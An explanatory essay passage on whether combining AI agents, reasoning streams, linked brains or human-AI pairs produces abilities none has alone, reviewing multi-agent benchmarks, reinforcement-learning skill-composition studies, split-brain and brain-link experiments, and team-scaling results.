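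The best specialist alone answered 35% of the GAIA questions, and the joined system answered 70%. The best system built by a single simulated developer was also a team of agents. It scored 67% and cost more than twice as much to run as the joined system. But the test used only half of GAIA's 165 public questions, so the joined system's three-point lead amounts to two or three questions.

Most of the jump from 35% to 70% probably came from choosing well among specialists that could answer different questions, rather than from specialists jointly solving problems that none could solve alone. Hanjie and colleagues also tried sending each whole question to one specialist, with the option of trying another before settling on an answer, and that scored about 62%. Dividing questions between specialists added only about eight points. The coordinator, itself a capable language model, may also have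 done some of the reasoning.

A weak agent could still be valuable in the right group. Hanjie and colleagues took a group of agents built for web searches, which scored 40% on GAIA, and added one agent designed to fill the group's gaps. This raised the score to 53%, although the new agent scored only 19% alone.

Joining was less useful when every question needed the same skill. On SealQA, which is almost entirely about searching the web, dividing the work cost more and produced worse answers than giving the whole question to one agent. Each handover could lose information, and the agents' strengths were too similar to make up for that.

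### Learning to combine skills

A single model can also have two skills and fail to combine them. Several recent experiments test whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can teach it to combine them.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a word and another might double its last letter, so that "cat" becomes "tac" and then "tacc". After the model had practised combining two functions, it could also combine more than two. It could also combine skills in a different task where it had practised them only separately. Training the model to imitate text from the same data had none of these effects.

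However, the model had to practice combining functions to learn how to do it. In a separate post about the experiment, Yuan and colleagues explain that a model rewarded only for using single functions became very good at those but still couldn't combine them.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry with tasks such as keeping track of a list. A model might start with [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from 0, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models that practised single changes got better at those but improved little on sequences, whereas models that practised sequences generally improved at both.

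Mistakes accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps correctly only about 36% of the time. Switching between kinds of steps caused further trouble. The hardest tasks split the work into branches and then required the model to combine the results. Models that had practised only the separate steps could do each one nearly perfectly, but their accuracy soon fell to almost zero as these problems got longer. A mind with many streams of thought would also have to combine the results of separate branches.

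Researchers disagree about how much help a model needs before reinforcement learning works. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a model arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation and then rewarded it for solving chains of three to five problems. The model improved substantially if it had earlier seen worked examples of two-problem chains, but not at all if it had seen only single problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions through reinforcement learning.

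The two findings may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues' model could start with combinations of two functions, which it might sometimes get right by luck. Chains of three to five problems are harder, and a model that never solves one gets no reward to learn from. If so, a system needs some early success at combining its skills, from worked examples or easy problems.

Success also depends on how the skills are combined. In Park, Kaur and Arora's *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target value. They learned to handle more numbers and new arrangements, but remained unreliable on some of them. They learned expressions with evenly sized parts, such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3), more easily than ones with many calculations nested inside one another. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical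 skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both, with exceptions when the skills were closely related.

A model that learns to combine steps may have gained a new ability, or it may only have become more likely to use an old one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied this question with a small artificial language whose rules they knew completely. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model had to use such rules to reduce a long string to a single letter. Before reinforcement learning, it solved only 17.5% of the test problems, and none in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

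It did this by discovering shortcuts. The two rules above turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a", and the trained model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a", a step nobody had shown it. In a related experiment with logic circuits, an existing language model also learned valid shortcuts that it had rarely found before.

The model needed the shortcuts because it could write only a limited amount, and the hard problems were too long to solve one rule at a time. With more space, the original rules would have been enough, so the ability was new in practice but not in principle. The same may be true of many useful skills that people learn by practice.

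### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person and an AI system working together do worse, on average, than the better of the two does alone, even though their different strengths should make them good partners. The pair beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the better partner, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Pairs also tended to do worse than the better partner when choosing between given options. They showed some sign of doing better when creating something, but few of the experiments involved creative work.

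A simple example shows why. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, an AI diagnoses 90 correctly, and their mistakes are independent:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

At least one of them diagnoses 98 of the patients correctly, so the pair could in theory do much better than the AI. But in the 26 cases where only one is right, they have to decide which. Always trusting the AI gives 90 correct diagnoses. If the doctor chooses between the two answers no better than chance, the pair will get 72 + 13 = 85 diagnoses right, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI. To beat the AI, the doctor has to choose correctly in at least 19 of the 26 cases.

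Something like this may have happened in an experiment reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024). Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, and doctors with only their usual sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group, so doctors with access to it gained little of its advantage.

Zöller and colleagues (2025) had more success by taking the decision away from the doctor. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes*, they used a fixed rule to combine diagnoses that doctors and several language models had made independently for more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models made different mistakes, and doctors often had the right answer when the models were wrong.

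A mixed group is more reliable than its best member, but in almost every case it gets right, at least one member had already suggested the right diagnosis. The rule helps to find the right answer among the members' suggestions, whereas the model that knew the made-up words and the model that could add had to produce an answer that neither could have suggested alone.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

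In science, the most valuable combination may be of two facts that nobody has connected. In the best-known example, *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical articles that rarely cited each other.

One group of articles was about Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow in the cold, turning them white and numb. These articles reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, stuck together too easily. The other group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, which neither group had suggested.

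DiGiacomo and colleagues tested fish oil in a small trial of 32 patients with Raynaud's phenomenon, published in 1989. Patients with the ordinary form of the disease could tolerate cold for longer when they took it, but it didn't clearly help those whose symptoms came from another illness.

Both facts had been public, but a specialist in one subject had little reason to read about the other. Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist are in the same situation, and the case supports their view that two fields can together contain a discovery that neither contains alone. The case also shows that one person with a good library can find such a link, so although the discovery was new to the specialists, it did not require an ability that humans lack.

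A machine that has read everything could find many more links of this kind, but most would be wrong. If fish oil has 20 known effects on the body and each effect is relevant to 50 diseases, it might help up to 1,000 diseases. Each link could look reasonable on paper and still fail in a trial because the effect was too small or something else cancelled it. Part of Swanson's achievement was choosing a link worth testing.

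### Erdős problems, 722 manuscripts and an enzyme

Large language models are trained on text from more fields than any person has read about, and companies now credit them with original results. If this breadth is what helps them, some of these results should depend on links between fields.

The problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are a useful test because a public website tracks which ones are open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the model had found existing papers with solutions he hadn't known about. This was useful, and it resembles Swanson's work in that the knowledge was public but hadn't reached someone who wanted it. However, finding a finished solution doesn't require joining two ideas.

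Later, in January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, the system that writes proofs in Lean, together produced an original solution to Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates the proof into ordinary mathematics. The proof takes the primes one at a time and uses a nineteenth-century theorem about how often each prime divides certain numbers. This is a case of joined modules because two different systems took part, but the problem and the method both belong to number theory, and the proof doesn't depend on a link to a distant field.

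On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't made public. Many come with Lean proofs, and the rest could contain errors, according to the company's *Sharing AI Progress in Mathematics* and a report by The Next Web. Even when a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to judge how important it is and how it relates to earlier work.

One manuscript offers a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Mathematicians have long studied the objects in this case with methods from both geometry and number theory. Even if the proof is correct and uses both, it would rely on a link between the two subjects that mathematicians already knew. A finished proof also doesn't show how the model arrived at it, so checking the manuscripts won't reveal whether the model's breadth was necessary.

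Researchers could test whether knowing two fields helps a model prove theorems that draw on both. They could train two models with the same amount of computation, but leave one field out of the second model's training data and replace it with more text about the other field. If only the model trained on both fields found the proof, and this happened with many theorems, breadth would be the likely reason. The experiment would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

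Anthropic's claim about an enzyme is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Reuters reported the company's announcement that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *Did Anthropic's AI Really Make a Scientific Discovery on Its Own?* in The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, specialists already knew about the system, and part of Claude's contribution may have come from them. The discovery might still be a good example of people and an AI working together, but it isn't evidence that Claude found a link between fields that specialists had missed.

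## What split, linked and distributed brains show

Sotala and Valpola's design for a mind with several streams of thought assumes that a human brain can run only one. Experiments on attention suggest this is roughly right. Studies of divided brains and of brains that researchers have wired together offer some evidence of what might change if a mind had more than one stream.

### One decision at a time

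In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris reported that 46% of 192 viewers missed the unexpected appearance of a person in a gorilla suit or, in some versions, a woman with an umbrella.

Another limit appears when two tasks require decisions at almost the same time. Suppose you have to say whether a tone is high or low, and press one of two keys depending on which letter appears on a screen. You take noticeably longer to press the key if the letter appears a twentieth of a second after the tone than if it appears a full second after. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that you can hear and see at the same time, and speak and press at the same time, but have to choose the two responses one after the other.

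Practice can shrink the delay, and a few people are unusually good at combining tasks. Watson and Strayer (2010), in *Supertaskers*, had 200 people drive in a simulator while doing a second task, which was to memorise words and check sums. About 2.5% did as well on both tasks together as on each separately. A machine with many streams of thought would have to be compared with these people, though they were doing only two tasks at once.

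### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. They count only differences that matter to the task. For a fast typist, which key comes next matters, but how hard the finger hits it doesn't. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

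People seem to take in information about as slowly. One champion at blindfolded solving studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second.

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The rates in Zheng and Meister's table range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. But this variation is tiny compared with the gap they want to explain, since the light-sensitive cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

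Zheng and Meister prefer an evolutionary explanation for why people think about one thing at a time. The first brains steered animals towards food and away from danger, and an animal can only go one way at a time. Human thought may have inherited this design. They point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could follow many lines of play at once would have a powerful advantage.

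The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the case for the estimate of 10 bits per second was very strong for conscious tasks but left out the unconscious control of standing and walking. He and a colleague, Pruszynski, later replied to the estimate in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube, which takes precise work by fingers, muscles and the sense of touch, although the estimate counts only the choice of which face to turn.

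Both sides could be right, because the brain as a whole can process far more than 10 bits per second while deliberate choices remain slow. The many-streams claim is about those deliberate choices. However, a low rate doesn't prove there is only one stream, since ten streams carrying one bit per second each would also total 10 bits per second. The delay when people make two decisions at once is better evidence for a single stream. Jiang adds that the existing estimates all come from what people do with their bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible.

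### Two searches in one head

Surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side, and after the operation it can no longer share that information with the other half in the usual way. The separation could be an advantage if the two halves have different tasks.

Holtzman and Gazzaniga (1985), in *Enhanced Dual Task Performance Following Corpus Commissurotomy in Humans*, tested this with one split-brain patient. Marks appeared one after another in a grid on the left and, at the same time, in another grid on the right, and viewers had to remember the marks' positions. Ordinary people did well when both grids showed the same sequence, but much worse when the sequences differed. The patient did about equally well in both cases, and so did better than ordinary people when the sequences differed.

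In *Independent Hemispheric Attentional Systems Mediate Visual Search in Split-Brain Patients* (1989), Steven Luck and colleagues had two patients look for a target among similar items. Ordinary people took longer with every item added on either side. The patients searched about twice as fast when the items were spread across both sides as when all were on one side, as if each half of the brain was searching its own side. Gazzaniga later wrote that ordinary people need about 70 milliseconds more for every two items added. At that rate, 20 extra items add 0.7 seconds to one search, but only 0.35 seconds if two simultaneous searches share them equally.

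These results are the closest thing to evidence that a person can gain an ability by running two processes at once. They come from only a few patients, who were compared with ordinary volunteers, not with the best performers. They also fit poorly with the argument that linking modules adds abilities, because the patients gained this ability when they lost a link. In an ordinary brain, the connection between the halves apparently makes it harder for them to work on different things.

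The advantage doesn't seem to extend to decisions. In *Sequential Operation of Disconnected Cerebral Hemispheres in Split-Brain Patients*, Pashler and colleagues (1994) gave each half of the brain its own choice to make. The second response was still delayed when the two choices came close together. Split-brain surgery leaves deeper parts of the brain connected, and these may force the decisions to happen one at a time.

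### What the patients lost

The same split that speeds up the patients' search makes other tasks harder. If two shapes flash briefly on opposite sides of a screen, they usually can't say whether the shapes match. This is the two-coin problem without the connection that would bring the two reports together. Many patients also can't name an object that flashes on the left, because the right half of the brain sees it and the left half usually controls speech. In daily life they can get around much of this by moving their eyes so that both halves see everything.

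*Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (Pinto et al., 2017) concludes that split-brain surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious person rather than creating two minds. The two patients tested could report that something had appeared, and roughly where, anywhere in their field of view. They could do this by speaking or with either hand, whereas textbooks say that only the left hand can respond to things on the left. However, the patients couldn't compare shapes on opposite sides.

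Critics, including Gazzaniga, replied that the halves may be giving each other cues, such as a small movement that one half makes and the other feels. They also pointed to the deeper pathways that surgeons don't cut. The dispute doesn't change the search results, which are about speed, but it affects what they imply. If Pinto and colleagues are right, a single mind can run two searches at once, and Sotala and Valpola's case for expecting two connected brains to become one mind is weaker.

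### Four rats and a computer

Researchers have connected the brains of several animals, but only through a computer. Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015), in *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, implanted electrodes in the part of rats' brains that handles touch. The electrodes delivered patterns of electrical pulses and recorded how neurons responded. Software then used the responses to predict which of two patterns the rats had received.

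In one experiment, three rats passed a pattern along like a rumour:

1. The first rat received one of the two patterns, and the software guessed which from its brain activity.
2. The second rat received the pattern that the software had guessed.
3. The third rat received the guess from the second rat's activity.
4. The first rat received the guess from the third rat's activity, and the software made a final guess.

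The relay counted as a success only if all four steps were right. The results for this and two other tasks were:

| Task | Linked rats | Single rats | No pulses delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two patterns apart | 74% | 61% | 54% |
| Pass a pattern through four steps | 35% | 16% | 8% |
| Compare two patterns | 45% | 30% | 23% |

The linked rats did better on all three, but they were compared with the average single rat, not the best one. Having four noisy signals instead of one would also produce much of the gain. If each rat's signal alone gives the right answer 61% of the time, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging four gives about 72%. The linked rats scored 74%, using software that gave more weight to the most informative neurons. Pais-Vieira and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to this redundancy and part to the rats sharing the work of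 paying attention.

The comparison task resembles the two-coin problem, except that the step that needed both pieces of information took place outside the brains. Two pairs of rats each received a pattern, and the two patterns could be the same or different. A computer program compared the two pairs' guesses, then sent all four rats a new pattern that stood for "same" or "different". The rats only had to respond to that pattern. A simple weather forecast worked the same way, with a rule in the software combining the two inputs, rising temperature and falling air pressure.

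The rats played an active part, since the group did much worse under anaesthesia. But the link between them was extremely slow. Choosing between two patterns conveys at most one bit, and a standard trial lasted about 25 seconds, so the rate was at most 0.04 bits per second. That is 250 times slower than Zheng and Meister's estimate for one person. The researchers also recorded from no more than 66 neurons at a time, while Sotala and Valpola think merging two minds would take at least millions of connections. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether merged minds would have new abilities.

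The same laboratory connected monkeys in a different way. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), three monkeys moved a virtual arm using only their brain activity. Each monkey controlled two of the three dimensions, such as height and width, and together they moved the arm through all three. Any monkey can move its own arm in three dimensions, and these monkeys needed each other only because the researchers had given each one part of the controls.

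### BrainNet

Three people used a similar link to play a simple version of the video game Tetris, in which a falling block has to fit a gap. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, tested five groups, each with two Senders and a Receiver in separate rooms. Only the Senders could see the gap, and only the Receiver could rotate the block:

1. Each Sender looked at one of two lights, one for "rotate" and one for "don't rotate". The lights flashed at different speeds, so electrodes on the scalp could detect which one the Sender was watching.
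2. A magnetic coil near the back of the Receiver's head delivered a pulse for each Sender. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash of light, which meant "rotate", while a weak one had no visible effect.
3. The Receiver chose by looking at one of two flashing lights.
4. The Senders saw the result and could send a correction.

The groups chose correctly in about 81% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Each Sender transmitted one bit per round, and safety rules required eight seconds between the two pulses. Even if everything else had been instantaneous, the Receiver would have got at most a quarter of a bit per second, which is much slower than hearing "rotate" over the telephone.

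The researchers also made one Sender in each group unreliable by reversing that person's correct answers, so that the wrong message reached the Receiver in 10 of the 16 trials. The Receivers gradually learned to rely on the other Sender. The link let Receivers act on a gap they couldn't see. But on a measure that counts both missed and unnecessary rotations, the groups did better than their bad Senders and worse than their good ones, who could see the gap and already knew the answer.

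Faster equipment would help, though perhaps less than expected. More electrodes can make it easier to detect what a person has decided, but Jiang's paper on bandwidth argues that people would still need time to decide and to confirm that they want to express the decision. A brain implant might read out several words a speaker is considering before the speaker has chosen one.

### Two people who talk

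Ordinary conversation already lets two people do some tasks better than either could alone. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues showed pairs of people two brief displays of faint striped patches. Each person said which display contained a patch with slightly more contrast than the rest. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer.

A person's sensitivity, s, measures how small a difference in contrast they can reliably detect, with higher values for sharper observers. The pairs' results fitted this rule:

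joint sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

The rule follows if two people tell each other how confident they are and weight both reports equally. Suppose each person's confidence is a signal proportional to their sensitivity, plus random noise of size 1. Adding the two gives a signal proportional to s₁ + s₂, but the noise grows only to √2 because independent errors partly cancel.

If one partner has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.5, the pair's sensitivity is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, slightly above the better partner's own. If the second partner has only 0.3, the pair's sensitivity falls to about 0.92, below the better partner's own. To break even, the weaker partner needs √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity. Bahrami and colleagues created unequal pairs by adding visual noise to one person's display, and those pairs did perform worse than their better member.

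A weak partner harms the pair only because the pair trusts both people's confidence equally. If the two knew how reliable each of them was, they could weight their judgments as in the mug example, and their joint sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²). That gives 1.12 when the partner's sensitivity is 0.5 and 1.04 when it is 0.3. The Receivers in BrainNet learned a crude form of this weighting when they came to favour one Sender.

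But two people also get two looks at the displays. If the better partner could look twice, with independent errors each time, their sensitivity would rise from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. No weaker partner could bring the pair to that level under either formula. Talking therefore helped these pairs combine two attempts at a task that either could do alone. It didn't give them anything like the answer to the two-coin problem, although people can also solve that problem by talking if each sees one coin and tells the other what it shows.

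### Octopuses and joined twins

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and more than half of them are in its arms. Sumbre and colleagues (2001) found that an arm disconnected from the brain could still make a normal-looking reaching movement when they stimulated its nerves, so the arm contains the program for that movement. Gutnick and colleagues (2011) showed that the brain can also control an arm's path. Their octopuses learned to guide one arm through a maze to food that they could see but the arm couldn't sense from a distance.

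The experiments show only that an octopus's arms can control movement locally, though some writers infer that the animal has nine minds, or a separate stream of thought in each arm. A person's spinal cord also controls some movements, as when a hand pulls back from a hot pan before the person feels pain. To show that an arm has its own stream of thought, researchers would need evidence that it can do something more demanding, such as learning to solve one problem while the brain and the other arms work on different ones.

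Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are the best-known case of two people with joined brains. Brain scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the structures that relay most signals from the senses. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2011 that when a doctor covered one twin's eyes and flashed a light at the other's, electrodes picked up a response from the visual area of the twin whose eyes were covered. Their family says that each can sometimes see what the other sees and taste what the other eats, and that they seem to share thoughts without speaking.

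The scans and the measured response to the light, together with what the twins and their family report, make it reasonable to infer that the twins share experiences. The light test doesn't address whether they also share thoughts. The twins have distinct personalities and sometimes disagree, so a natural connection between two brains evidently doesn't have to produce a single mind. A version of the two-coin test in which each twin sees only one of the coins and they can't talk would show whether they can combine what they see, but no such experiment appears to have been published.

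## Whether many AI streams working in parallel outdo one

AI models are easier to test than brains because researchers can run ten copies of a model, choose what each copy sees, and compare the group with a single copy given the same total computation.

### Votes, debates, coordinators and shared memory

The simplest way to use several streams is to ask copies of a model the same question, let each reason separately, and take the most common answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes this method, which researchers call self-consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time. If three attempts are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

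0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, so voting makes a weak model worse.

In a debate, copies of a model answer a question separately, then criticise one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research, inspired by Minsky's society of mind, in which debate reduced errors in maths word problems and factual questions. A model that reviews its own work can become more confident in a mistake, while another copy may lead it to a different answer.

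A third option is to make one copy the coordinator. It divides the task, gives each part to a worker, reads the workers' reports and writes the final answer.

Voters share nothing while they work. Debaters and workers exchange messages, but each keeps its own record of what it has seen, and the others receive only what it writes to them. In Sebo's terms, this exchange is ordinary communication rather than a direct connection.

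*Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a scattered mind. Its method runs several copies of a model with one shared attention cache, the store of intermediate results a model keeps about the text so far. Each copy can immediately use what another has written, even in the middle of a sentence. The copies write separate streams but share one working memory, and no copy has to be in charge.

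### Three ways to get more from copies

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) shows mathematically that copies of one model can together produce outputs that a single copy can't. In their theory, an output is a mixture of ingredients, such as the topics in a reading list. The model can produce only some mixtures, and a prompt can specify only broad features of the mixture. Combining outputs can overcome these limits in three ways.

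"Feasibility expansion" means combining a model's outputs into one that the model couldn't produce by itself. Suppose a model can't list real papers without inventing at least as many. One copy lists ten real papers and ten invented ones. Another copy, given a different prompt, lists the same ten real papers and ten different invented ones. Keeping only the titles that appear on both lists leaves the ten real papers, a list that neither copy could have written.

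"Support expansion" overcomes a limit of the prompt. Suppose you want five papers on pure economics and five on pure computing, but can only ask for "economics" and "computing". A pure paper earns one point for its own subject, while a paper on the economics of computing earns 0.6 for each:

Five pure papers of each kind: 5 points for economics, 5 for computing  
Ten mixed papers: 6 points for economics, 6 for computing

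A model asked for papers on both economics and computing will therefore return only papers that mix the two. But if you ask one copy only for economics papers and another only for computing papers, each will return papers purely on its own subject, and you can take five from each.

In "binding set contraction", a limit on what the model can write makes up for a limit on what you can ask for. Suppose you want plain substance but can only ask for text that sounds expert or friendly. A line of jargon adds one point for expertise, a line of chat adds one for friendliness, and a line of substance adds only 0.2 to each. The model can't write more padding (jargon or chat) than substance. Asked for twenty expert-sounding lines, it writes ten of substance and ten of jargon, the most the limit allows. Asked for twenty friendly lines, it writes the same substance and ten lines of chat. Keeping only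 the lines the two texts share leaves the substance. A single copy could write the substance alone, but no available prompt would make it do so.

None of the three applies if the model could have produced the combined output and one copy came close enough to it. Close enough means that the copy's output contains every ingredient of the combined output and is not at any limit that the combined output has moved away from. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining then adds nothing, however limited the prompts are. A vote is a simple example, because at least one copy has already given the winning answer.

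They also produced all three effects with real models, including GPT-5.4, in a small test with reading lists. But they compare against a single request to a single copy, and one stream could write both lists in turn and then compare them. The theory therefore supports making several attempts and combining them, whether or not the attempts happen at the same time.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

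In Riedl's guessing game, ten agents had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target, without seeing one another's guesses. Copies that all react the same way do badly, because if the total is 10 too high and every agent lowers its number by 10, the total becomes 90 too low. The agents need to take different roles, with some changing their numbers a lot and others hardly at all.

To measure synergy, Riedl calculated how well the group's current error predicted its next one, and subtracted what each agent's guess predicted alone:

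score = I(group's error now; group's next error) − sum of I(one agent's guess now; group's next error)

If the group's error gives 0.5 bits of information about the next error and each of the ten guesses gives 0.03 bits, the score is 0.5 − (10 × 0.03) = 0.2 bits. A positive score indicates synergy, but the score can miss synergy because it subtracts the same information more than once when several agents share it. Riedl therefore also measured what pairs of agents jointly revealed about their own next guesses, and compared the results with shuffled data.

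Riedl tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a persona with a job and a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl found synergy with all three prompts, but the evidence comes from pooling the groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on the main score, which is no more than chance would produce.

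The prompts had a clearer effect on how the agents coordinated. Personas made the differences between agents more stable, and the instruction to think about others made these differences stronger. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. But adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair improved the prediction very little, so most of this predictability came from agents aligning with one another.

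Better coordination didn't make the GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful, but three other capable models succeeded more often with personas than without. Among the GPT-4.1 groups, neither synergy nor shared information predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Thinking about others could also backfire, since agents running the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless loops.

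In a preliminary test with groups of 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent reduced the odds of success in the game by about 8%. At that rate, the odds for 15 agents are about 37% of those for three.

### One agent and a team with the same budget

Reports of successful teams often compare them with a single agent that did much less work. In *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents beat a single agent by 90% on an internal research test, but that such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. It also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web research test.

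Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove this advantage. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same instructions and tools, and the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. They compared it with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
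- Debating agents exchange messages with one another and try to agree.
- A coordinator gives work to the others and checks what they return.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets the workers talk to one another.

The tasks came from six benchmarks, and one model was no longer available for two of them, which left 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. These are the average success rates for the single agent and for the best and worst kinds of team:

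| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In financial analysis, the best team had a coordinator that combined the findings of agents working in parallel. One agent could study the news and regulations, another the company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations. A single agent looked at these one after another and often didn't get far with any of them.

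The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting. Amdahl's law explains why the extra agents couldn't speed this up, but the team did worse than the single agent because it used some of its limited budget on messages instead of the task.

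Averaged across all the tasks, using a team made almost no difference. Debating teams succeeded 47.7% of the time and single agents 46.6%. Independent agents did worst, at 37.0%, but they didn't vote on their answers, so this isn't evidence against voting. Debate may not be worth its cost compared with voting, since Kim and colleagues cite a finding by Smit and colleagues that debate did not reliably outperform methods such as self-consistency.

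Some differences in the table are too small to mean much. For software repair and command-line tasks, each combination of model and design was tested on only 20 problems, so the results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

### The cost of talking

A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning per task. Independent agents needed 11 between them, debating agents 26, teams with a coordinator 28, and hybrid teams 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the total number of turns, T, in a team of n agents:

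T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For large teams, doubling the number of agents multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. If each team had 4,800 tokens in total, the average budget in the study, a team of three would have about 200 tokens per turn and a team of ten about 30, enough for one or two short sentences.

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have too little room to reason once a team grows beyond three or four, but their results are less definite because the figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations. In their tests of teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, although debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

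The budgets were also probably not equal. Single agents and teams with a coordinator had almost the same average success rate, but Kim and colleagues report that the single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which suggests that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation would make the teams' failures in Minecraft more striking, but it might also explain part of their success in financial analysis.

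### Whether better models gain less

Kim and colleagues think a team usually stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. The team then has less left to gain, but the overhead of coordination remains. If they are right, a team's advantage on any particular task should shrink as models improve.

Their results fit this rule only partly. Debating teams gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, but most teams gained little or nothing on command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34% of the time. The effect was also no longer statistically significant once they accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. The six benchmarks differ in many ways besides difficulty, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

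In financial analysis, the models that did better alone gained proportionally less from a coordinator. OpenAI's models went from 46.5% alone to 79% with a coordinator, and Google's from 28% to 74%. But the gain for OpenAI's models was still large, at more than 30 percentage points.

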